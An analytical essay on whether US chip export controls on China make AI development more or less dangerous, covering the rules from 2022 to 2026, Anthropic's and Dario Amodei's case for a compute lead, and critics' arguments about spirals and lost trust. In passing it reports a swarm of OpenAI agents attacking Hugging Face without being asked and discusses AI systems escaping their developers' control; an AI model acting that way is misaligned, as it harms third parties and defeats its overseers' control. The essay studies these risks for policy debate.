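# Do chip export controls on China make the AI race more or less dangerous?

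## What the controls restrict and what "dangerous" means here

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep China from acquiring the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Most of the debate over this policy is about military strength and company profits. A narrower debate, among people who worry about AI itself, is about safety. Some of them think the controls give American developers time to be careful, and others think the controls make the rivalry with China more reckless.

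### Chips, and the machines that make them

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large number of parameters until the model's output fits the data, which takes far more arithmetic than ordinary processors can handle. AI chips do many calculations at once, a design that comes from computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the move from games to AI to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used graphics chips from the American company Nvidia to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. Running a finished model takes the same kind of chip. The capacity to train and run models is usually called compute, and frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, buy as much of it as they can get.

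Few firms can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design them. TSMC in Taiwan, which The Indian Express describes as the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures Nvidia's. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy and is also in short supply. The factories depend on a few toolmakers, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over many of these foreign goods because they are made with American technology.

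Export controls on chips take effect sooner than controls on chipmaking machines. Blocking a chip shipment reduces the compute that Chinese companies can install this year, though a licence next year would undo much of the effect. Blocking a machine sale doesn't affect this year's data centres, but it limits how many good chips Chinese factories can make several years from now. Because the machines need servicing, a ban on maintenance can also hurt factories that already own them.

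The two measures also affect Chinese chipmakers differently. Withholding only chips gives those firms customers who have few other suppliers, while withholding machines makes it harder for the firms to fill the orders. Someone can therefore consistently support selling the chips and withholding the machines. The Trump administration came close to that position in 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to the American advantage, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). At the time, the Commerce Department was licensing sales of fairly advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

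A Chinese company can also use chips it doesn't own, for example by renting time over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre. The term "chip denial" covers government measures to restrict chips, machines and remote use.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They restricted advanced computing chips, items for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced semiconductors. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls them the biggest shift in decades in American policy on technology exports to China.

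Chip designers responded with products that fell just under the limits, so BIS changed the test in October 2023. The first rules had relied partly on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, so a designer could slow the connection without reducing the chip's computing performance. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the new test was performance density, which relates a chip's computing performance to its area. BIS also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, to block shipment through third parties, and added more chipmaking equipment to the list. Companies with headquarters in China now needed a licence wherever they took delivery. In December 2024 BIS issued further controls, including one on certain high-bandwidth memory for advanced computing.

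After that the direction of policy is harder to read. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it kept the existing controls on China. It had halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fit within the limits for China, in April, but reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In November it blocked the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, the strongest chip of the older Hopper generation, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the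 proceeds going to the United States.

BIS turned that announcement into a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, it would review applications case by case for chips below two ceilings. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) lists these as a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. To protect American buyers, the conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to customers in the United States for use there. The Chinese recipient must also screen out barred parties who might seek remote access.

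Reuters reports that the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Far fewer arrived, because Beijing held back imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. For part of 2026, China's own import policy was therefore the binding limit on its supply of H200s. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200 deliveries reached China only in August, under Beijing's own import licences. In November, around 600,000 of the chips were still in storage in Hong Kong, according to The Indian Express.

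On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule with two main parts, which took effect three days later. One requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries from which BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. The other concerns remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold: a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or certain other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying a calculation by TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. (The same figures imply a TPP of roughly 16,000 for one such chip, comfortably under the January ceiling.)

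Under the remote-access part, data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or drop them, with an exemption for commercial recommender systems like those online shops and social media use. The legal basis for this part is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and that the bureau had backed a bill to give it this power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited the practice.

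A day after the rule appeared, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company had sold US$2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, gave no reason for stopping. The halt was the company's own decision, and the January licensing policy remains in effect.

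Congress may soon tighten the controls further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their advanced processors are, and that the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. None of the three bills was law when Eastland wrote.

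### What the controls are for

The controls' official purpose is military. The October 2023 rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), aims to keep China from technologies that would "modernize its military capabilities" in threatening ways. BIS's announcement of the December 2024 package, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), names advanced weapon systems and military uses of AI. Politicians add a second purpose, staying ahead. At a hearing on the controls on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott said, "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

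Both purposes differ from the safety argument, which holds that a developer with a comfortable advantage can slow down and test its systems properly. A government may want an advantage simply to enlarge it. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for reining in the unlimited development of AI, but argued that whatever one thinks of AI regulation, nobody wants the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. She was right to treat the two issues separately, because accepting the military case doesn't require accepting the safety case, and the military case may stand even if the safety case fails.

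The safety case also requires distinguishing the lead from the compute gap. The lead is how many months one side's best models are ahead of the other's. The compute gap is the ratio of the two sides' total AI computing capacity. If American companies had ten times the compute of Chinese ones, Chinese models might still trail by only a few months, because their developers use chips more efficiently, read published research, or train on the outputs of stronger American models (distillation). Controls act directly on the compute gap, but any extra time for safety work has to come from the lead. How much a larger compute gap lengthens the lead is an empirical question.

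### Three dangers

"Dangerous" can mean at least three things here, and they do not rise and fall together.

One danger is an accident caused by haste. A developer that fears a rival may cut corners by skipping or shortening safety work, such as testing, safeguards, security and alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). The worst result would be loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. This could begin in either country without anyone intending harm.

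Misuse is a different danger, in which a person uses a model to do harm. A criminal might use a capable model to break into computer networks, or a terrorist might use one for advice on a weapon. The risk depends on how capable the models within such people's reach are and how good their safeguards are. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them, are especially hard to guard against misuse, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, so controls on their compute can affect misuse too, though they do nothing about the misuse of American models.

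Another danger is conflict between the states, which could range from trade retaliation to sabotage, a blockade or war, perhaps over Taiwan. This could happen even if every AI system worked as its makers intended.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 shows how one measure can lower one of these dangers and raise another. Rented chips abroad supply an estimated 24% of China's AI compute, according to figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. If Washington enforces the rule, Chinese developers will find it harder to train models near the frontier, and a highly capable open-weight model with weak safeguards should take longer to appear. That would lower the danger of misuse, at least for a time. But the rule also raises the danger of conflict. It puts at risk a US-China trade truce that expires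 on 10 January 2027, and The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened unspecified countermeasures.

The same rule's effect on haste is unclear without further evidence. American developers might hurry less with their rivals further behind, or they might keep racing one another. Chinese developers with less compute might use less of it for testing.

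These dangers can't be added up in a common unit, so two people could agree on every fact about chips and still disagree about the policy. Someone who thinks loss of control would be the end of everything will accept a good deal of trade conflict to make it less likely, while someone who thinks war over Taiwan is the nearer threat will not.

### Compared with what?

The useful comparison is between the current controls and somewhat looser or tighter ones, because the United States and China would still compete over AI if Washington repealed a licensing rule. When the United States allowed exports of the H200 chip, for example, China held back imports because it wanted its own chips.

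As of early December 2026, "as they are" means that Blackwell and newer chips are banned, exporters can apply for licences for the H200 although Nvidia has stopped shipping it, advanced chipmaking machines are restricted, and large-scale renting to Chinese companies needs a licence. A looser policy might allow unrestricted H200 sales, permit something like the B30A, or drop the licence requirement for renting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for more sales within some national-security limits, saying that a total ban would push China to build up its own industry. The three bills before Congress show what a tighter policy would look like.

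The United States has tightened, loosened and again tightened its controls in four years, so a finding about the rules of 2023 may not hold for those of late 2026. Findings about chip controls also may not apply to controls on chipmaking machines, whose effects come later and fall on different firms.

Supporters and critics of chip denial disagree on the following questions. Some people also think the answers depend on when the United States acts and what it offers China in return.

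1. How large a lead do the controls actually produce, once smuggling and rented compute have taken their share?
2. In formal models of a race, does a larger lead reduce corner-cutting, and under what assumptions?
3. Have American developers spent the lead they have on safety?
4. Does a shortage of compute make Chinese developers do less safety work, or do it worse?
5. Do the controls speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that needs no foreign help, and so use up the leverage they depend on?
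6. Does denial restrain the Chinese government or provoke it?
7. What did Western technology controls do to the Soviet Union, and to the arms race, during the Cold War?
8. What do scenario exercises suggest China would do if it found itself short of compute as AI became decisive?

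## The case that a compute lead makes room for safety

Suppose an American company has trained a model that behaves oddly in tests, and its engineers want four months to find out why. If the nearest Chinese developer is two months behind, the company would lose first place by waiting, but with an eighteen-month lead it would lose little besides some revenue. People who support denying chips to China on safety grounds want American developers to have the longer lead. Writers on AI forums often call this room to wait "slack".

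The full argument has five premises:

1. Controls widen the compute gap. This is an empirical claim about how many good chips each side ends up with.
2. A wider compute gap lengthens the lead. This is empirical too, but harder to measure.
3. A longer lead lowers the cost of delay. Part of this is arithmetic, as in the example above. The rest is a prediction that the people in charge will see it that way.
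4. Developers or governments spend the delay on safety. This is a prediction about behaviour.
5. A strong American position makes Beijing readier to talk about safety. This is also a prediction about behaviour, in this case that of a government whose deliberations outsiders can't observe.

If any of premises 1 to 4 is false, a lead produces no extra safety work. Talks with Beijing would be a further benefit, and a lead could bring them about even if American developers never slowed down.

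### Anthropic's two scenarios

Most of these premises appear in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The paper is mainly about political power and devotes only a few paragraphs to safety. Anthropic wants democracies, rather than the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), to shape how the world uses AI.

Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, would produce 4% as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that with stronger restrictions the United States would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. Yet it puts the current American lead at only "at least several months". Anthropic says the lead is no larger because Chinese developers smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American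 models. If Washington closed both routes, Anthropic thinks the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms itself takes compute, because researchers must run experiments, and that AI models increasingly help with the research. This is its answer to the obvious objection that scarcity will teach Chinese developers to do more with less. If so, a developer with more chips would also pull ahead in methods. The argument that a compute gap becomes a lasting lead depends on this empirical claim.

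If Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, Anthropic expects companies in both countries to feel more pressure to release products before taking prudent safety measures. It adds that governments could hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no example of a release that was rushed because of Chinese competition. The figures it gives next concern weak safety testing at Chinese developers, not whether a close race makes anyone less careful.

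The two scenarios are set in 2028, when Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies. In the first, policymakers have tightened the controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match a breakthrough American model released that year until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic calls this "critical breathing room" for democracies to set rules and norms. The United States also gains leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

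In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than its rivals do. Its military hackers get further into foreign infrastructure, and cheap Chinese AI spreads abroad through Huawei and Alibaba data centres.

The lead in this bad outcome is similar to the lead in 2026, but the outcome is worse because the models are far more powerful. The good outcome is a little surprising as an argument for caution, because Anthropic doesn't describe any developer in it holding a model back. The lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody has given any of it up.

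A lead can reduce the danger of misuse even if nobody slows down, though. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a comparable Chinese model, perhaps an open-weight one, arrives two years later instead of six months later, defenders have longer to make such repairs. The extra repairs would not reduce the danger of loss of control.

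Anthropic supports exchanges with Chinese experts on AI safety and claims that they go best when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities, but it says little about why. A supporter could argue that a government far behind gains more from an agreement that limits the leader, and that a leader with months to spare can safely offer one. Beijing may not reason that way.

### What Anthropic stands to gain

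Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Chinese developers sell models that approach American ones at a fraction of the cost, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes them as a threat to the market share of Anthropic and OpenAI. Less compute and less distillation would weaken those competitors. Promoting American AI abroad, which Anthropic also recommends, would enlarge its own market. Because advanced chips are scarce, keeping them out of China also leaves more for American buyers, including Anthropic.

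Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the same suspicion about Anthropic's later call for a slowdown. He points out that the company was then winning the AI race and preparing to go public, with talk of a $30 trillion market.

Anthropic may still be right despite its interest in the outcome, and Nvidia, which argues the other way, earns money from the sales Anthropic wants to stop. Anthropic's interest matters most for premise 4, that developers will use a lead to work on safety, because that claim is partly a promise about its own conduct. Chip counts can be checked without trusting Anthropic.

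### Amodei's essays, from 2025 to 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for export controls well before he argued for slowing down. In early January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for strong controls in a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Later that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the American frontier on some tasks. DeepSeek had said that training the model R1 was built on cost about $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and many people concluded that chips mattered less than they had thought.

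Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the same money or more on a smarter model. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $100 billion, so well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

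That would determine whether the world became "bipolar", with powerful AI in both countries, or "unipolar", with only the United States and its allies having it. Amodei feared that in a bipolar world China might devote more of its talent and money to military uses and come to dominate. In a unipolar world, the United States might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. His stated aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance. He did not suggest using the lead to go slower, and if a short lead could become permanent, that is, if anything, a reason to press on.

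A year later, in January 2026, Amodei called AI an existential risk but still held that democracies could not slow down, because autocracies would carry on without them (Puel 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*).

In September Amodei changed his mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face without being asked to. He wants companies to keep training models but improve them more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He believes that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers used that time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The extra time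 in that claim comes from slowing down, not from chip controls.

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the CCP. If they slow down more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible" (quoted by NDTV), and asks policymakers to avoid selling China advanced AI chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists restrictions on chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft of models.

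On this reasoning, a six-month lead allows about six months of slowing. To slow down for a year or two without falling behind, American developers would need roughly the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hoped for in May.

A lead over China does not reduce competition between American companies. A developer eighteen months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival may be only two weeks ahead of its nearest American one. Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, but concedes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The strongest version of Premise 4 is that a domestic law slows development and the lead over China removes the usual objection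 to passing it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also considers starting with domestic regulation and leaving international agreement until later.

Amodei also wants to negotiate with Beijing, but the controls would stay in place during the talks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible agreements in the September essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. In the November essay, Amodei summarises the plan as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

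### Spending a lead without losing it

The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims can conflict, because a country that uses up a twelve-month lead by slowing down ends up neck and neck with its rival, the condition Anthropic warns about, and loses the strong position that was supposed to help in talks.

The best answer comes from writers outside the companies, who doubt that each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Besides distilling American models, they reuse methods that American companies have already proven. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months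 behind without this help. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to learn from during that time, and the gap might hardly change.

That kind of delay leaves time for testing but doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. ChinaTalk also considers limits on compute or on using AI to automate AI research, which would slow that growth. These limits would use up part of the American lead, though probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than one might expect.

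80,000 Hours, a careers charity, makes a similar case in *China's AI runs on American chips*. It estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power but is only about six months ahead, and argues that China could not stay so close without American help. If that is right, the United States has room to slow down, provided it withdraws that help.

Supporters disagree about how long a lead a compute advantage provides. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, even with some smuggling and copying. That is two to four times the lead 80,000 Hours reports, although Alexander's estimate is based on a smaller compute gap. Alexander concluded that safety rules have too small an effect on the race to matter.

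Think tanks have argued for the early premises, though not always with safety as their aim. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a strategy with two parts for widening the compute gap, export controls and building more capacity at home and with partners. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But he warned that national totals can mislead, since China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to keep up. He expected that to become very hard around 2030, when a single frontier model might take millions of chips. He is concerned with who reaches human-level AI first and does not claim that the winner would be careful.

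In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei in supporting export controls but doubts that the aggressively adversarial framing that accompanies them will lead to good outcomes.

### Who should be first

A separate argument, often made alongside the one about slack, is that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI first, it should be a developer with better safeguards, answerable to a democratic government. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei predicts that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if they avoid those risks, he adds, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic's argument for democratic oversight is that AI could make repression easier, because dictators have always needed people to carry out their surveillance and arrests,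 and AI could free them from that need.

This argument doesn't depend on anyone slowing down. If American developers race flat out and use none of their lead for safety, the argument from slack gives no reason to want the lead. But the world is still better off with them in front if they are more careful and more accountable than Chinese developers would have been in their place. This argument still requires premises 1 and 2, along with a comparison of the two countries' safeguards and oversight. That comparison is empirical for today's models but a prediction for the most powerful future systems.

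The argument is weakest if both sides are too careless. If an American system built in a hurry escapes its makers' control, it hardly matters that a Chinese one would have escaped sooner. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier opened *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, by asking whether the free world could stay ahead of the authoritarian powers and whether it could avoid destroying itself along the way.

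People who want a lead to make room for safety support the same controls as people who care only about being first, but they would use some of the lead for safety work. Someone who cares only about being first has no reason to give up even a month of it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded, in a remark 80,000 Hours quotes, "So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours' own estimate of the lead is slightly shorter.

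## The case that denial makes the race more dangerous

Opponents of chip denial expect Beijing to worry as much as Washington does about how many months ahead or behind it is. They fear that a government cut off from the best chips will try harder to catch up and will be less willing to discuss safety with the country that cut it off. American companies can then cite China's efforts as a reason to go faster.

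In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Denial signals hostile intent. Chinese leaders see the controls as an attempt to hold their country down, whatever Washington says about weapons.
2. Beijing comes to treat AI as a contest for national survival.
3. It pays for its own chips, and Chinese companies pay for ways round the rules.
4. Chinese developers, being behind, hurry and cut corners. American developers and politicians cite China's progress and hurry too.
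5. The two governments lose the trust they would need for joint safety measures, such as common testing standards or an agreement to slow down.

The first four form a chain that ends in haste, a pattern political scientists call a spiral. The fifth depends only on the first, so trust could decline even if nobody rushed.

### Ding's doubts about a large lead

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, answered Anthropic's *2028* paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. Most of his reply attacks Anthropic's belief that transformative AI will arrive within about two years and spread almost at once. He discusses safety only in a footnote, which addresses the central argument for a lead.

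Anthropic had argued that neck-and-neck competition discourages responsible development. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes. He cites a formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which teams race to build powerful AI. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams increases the danger at low capability but reduces it at higher capability. This result concerns the number of competitors rather than the distance between them, so it supports Ding only loosely, but it does count against the assumption that more competition always means more danger. Ding argues only that people should study whether a large lead is safer before building a policy on it, and doesn't claim that such a lead would be harmful.

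Ding also argues that tighter chip controls will undermine Anthropic's stated goal of engaging China on AI safety, especially if on-chip verification becomes useful. On-chip verification uses mechanisms built into chips to let outsiders check how owners use them. Ding doesn't explain the connection, but presumably such a scheme works best if both countries run chips that both trust. China would be harder to include if it ran its own chips or smuggled ones.

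Ding then concedes that the controls might be worth the downside, and asks only that their supporters acknowledge it. His objection therefore leaves open whether the United States should keep the controls.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a fuller reply to the idea that a lead leaves room for safety. They address Leopold Aschenbrenner's version, in which the United States would "cash in" part of its lead on alignment work and then negotiate a safety regime from strength. They object that this plan assumes China would not start a preventive war while it was falling behind, and that Washington could afterwards intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. The plan also assumes that Washington would want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence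 would be aligned. This last objection seems to me the most damaging, since it would hold even if China did nothing.

### Is Beijing racing?

Beijing's public statements offer plenty of support for Premise 1. When the United States restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused it of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Ambassador Zhang Jun made a similar accusation in 2023, telling the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" sought "technological hegemony" and was maliciously obstructing the technological development of others (quoted in Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Governments say such things partly for effect, but Beijing has been consistent.

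Premise 2 is harder to establish. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, writes that party leaders frame AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival, but the statements he quotes are milder. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic technology", urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. The computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. These statements are good evidence that China wants to make its own chips (premise 3), but they don't show that Chinese leaders think their survival depends on reaching some level of AI first.

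Other critics of the race deny that China is in one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Yi-Ling Liu sets out the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore paths to general AI. Beijing also hasn't tried to gather the country's compute into one place, which Liu considers necessary for a serious state project.

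This evidence counts against the case that denial makes the race more dangerous. By the time Liu wrote, the controls had been in force for more than three years. If Beijing still wasn't racing, denial had not yet provoked the race that critics fear. Rendall and colleagues avoid this problem by making a prediction. They say China does not appear to be racing now but may feel compelled to if the race story takes hold. This version of premise 2 is more defensible, but little in four years of controls has so far confirmed it.

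### How one side's haste excuses the other's

Rendall and colleagues describe how a race would lead developers to cut corners. It would leave less time for alignment work and draw money and people away from it. Secrecy would make public debate about the risks harder. Developers would also disagree about what was safe, and the least cautious could decide for everyone by going ahead.

Fear of the other side adds to the danger. Officials who think defeat intolerable might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In formal race models it is called enmity, meaning how bad each side thinks it would be for the other to win safely. If denial raises enmity, it could make developers more reckless even while it lengthens the American lead.

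There is good evidence that Americans cite China when they want fewer rules on AI. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks said the model showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. A Lawfare article quotes advertisements that supported a moratorium on state AI laws and warned against letting China "get the upper hand".

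Probably not much of this comes from the chip controls. Liu traces the argument back to 2018, four years before the first controls, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. People who want to sell chips to China also use the language of a race. Nvidia says that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world, and Sacks has argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips. A government that lifted the controls could therefore still cite China as a reason not to regulate.

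Supporters of controls can also use Sacks's remark about R1. He was pointing to how close China had come, so they can answer that a longer lead would have left him without that argument. But in 2024, before R1 came out, opponents of California's SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, were already warning that the bill would let China take the lead. I therefore doubt that a longer lead would stop people from making the argument.

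Abiri finds a weaker version of the same behaviour in China. Between the draft and the final version of its 2023 rules for generative AI, Beijing dropped a blanket requirement for advance licensing and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. It kept security assessments and strict rules on content. Abiri admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because it deliberates in private. Accuracy rules also have little to do with loss of control, the risk that matters most, so relaxing one is poor evidence of cutting corners on that risk.

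### What the controls do to trust

Chinese scholars link the controls to AI safety more directly than Chinese ministries do. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao complains that Americans increasingly frame export controls and technology alliances in terms of national security, even though no country can manage the gravest AI risks alone. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in remarks reported by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) that "geopolitical interference is also a concern regarding AI safety." She wrote in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025) that some countries were trying to shut down collaborative platforms just when cooperation was most needed.

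The ministries' complaints in November 2026, as state media report them, do not mention AI safety. Guo spoke of economic coercion and damage to supply chains. The Commerce Ministry said that Washington had abused export controls and departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

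The controls do take up time in talks about AI. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) reports that Beijing apparently used the two governments' first official AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, to voice frustration over chips, while the Americans raised misuse and safety. The November 2026 rule came just before another planned dialogue on AI safety, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the chip dispute might affect that one too.

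Still, the export controls have not stopped Beijing from talking about AI. In November 2023, a month after Washington tightened the controls, China sent a delegation to Britain's AI safety summit, and Xi and Biden agreed to the talks later held in Geneva. The controls may have kept those talks from achieving anything, but talks on AI between wary rivals might have achieved little anyway.

In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo makes the strongest claim about lost cooperation, arguing that American policy has blocked an international safety regime because no rules can work globally without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. He says the United States has also made it harder for leading Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences by putting them on blacklists. He also cites Dario Amodei's 2017 warning that a US-China race could create "the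 perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo suggests talks about AGI, with looser controls on chips for running models as one possible way to build confidence.

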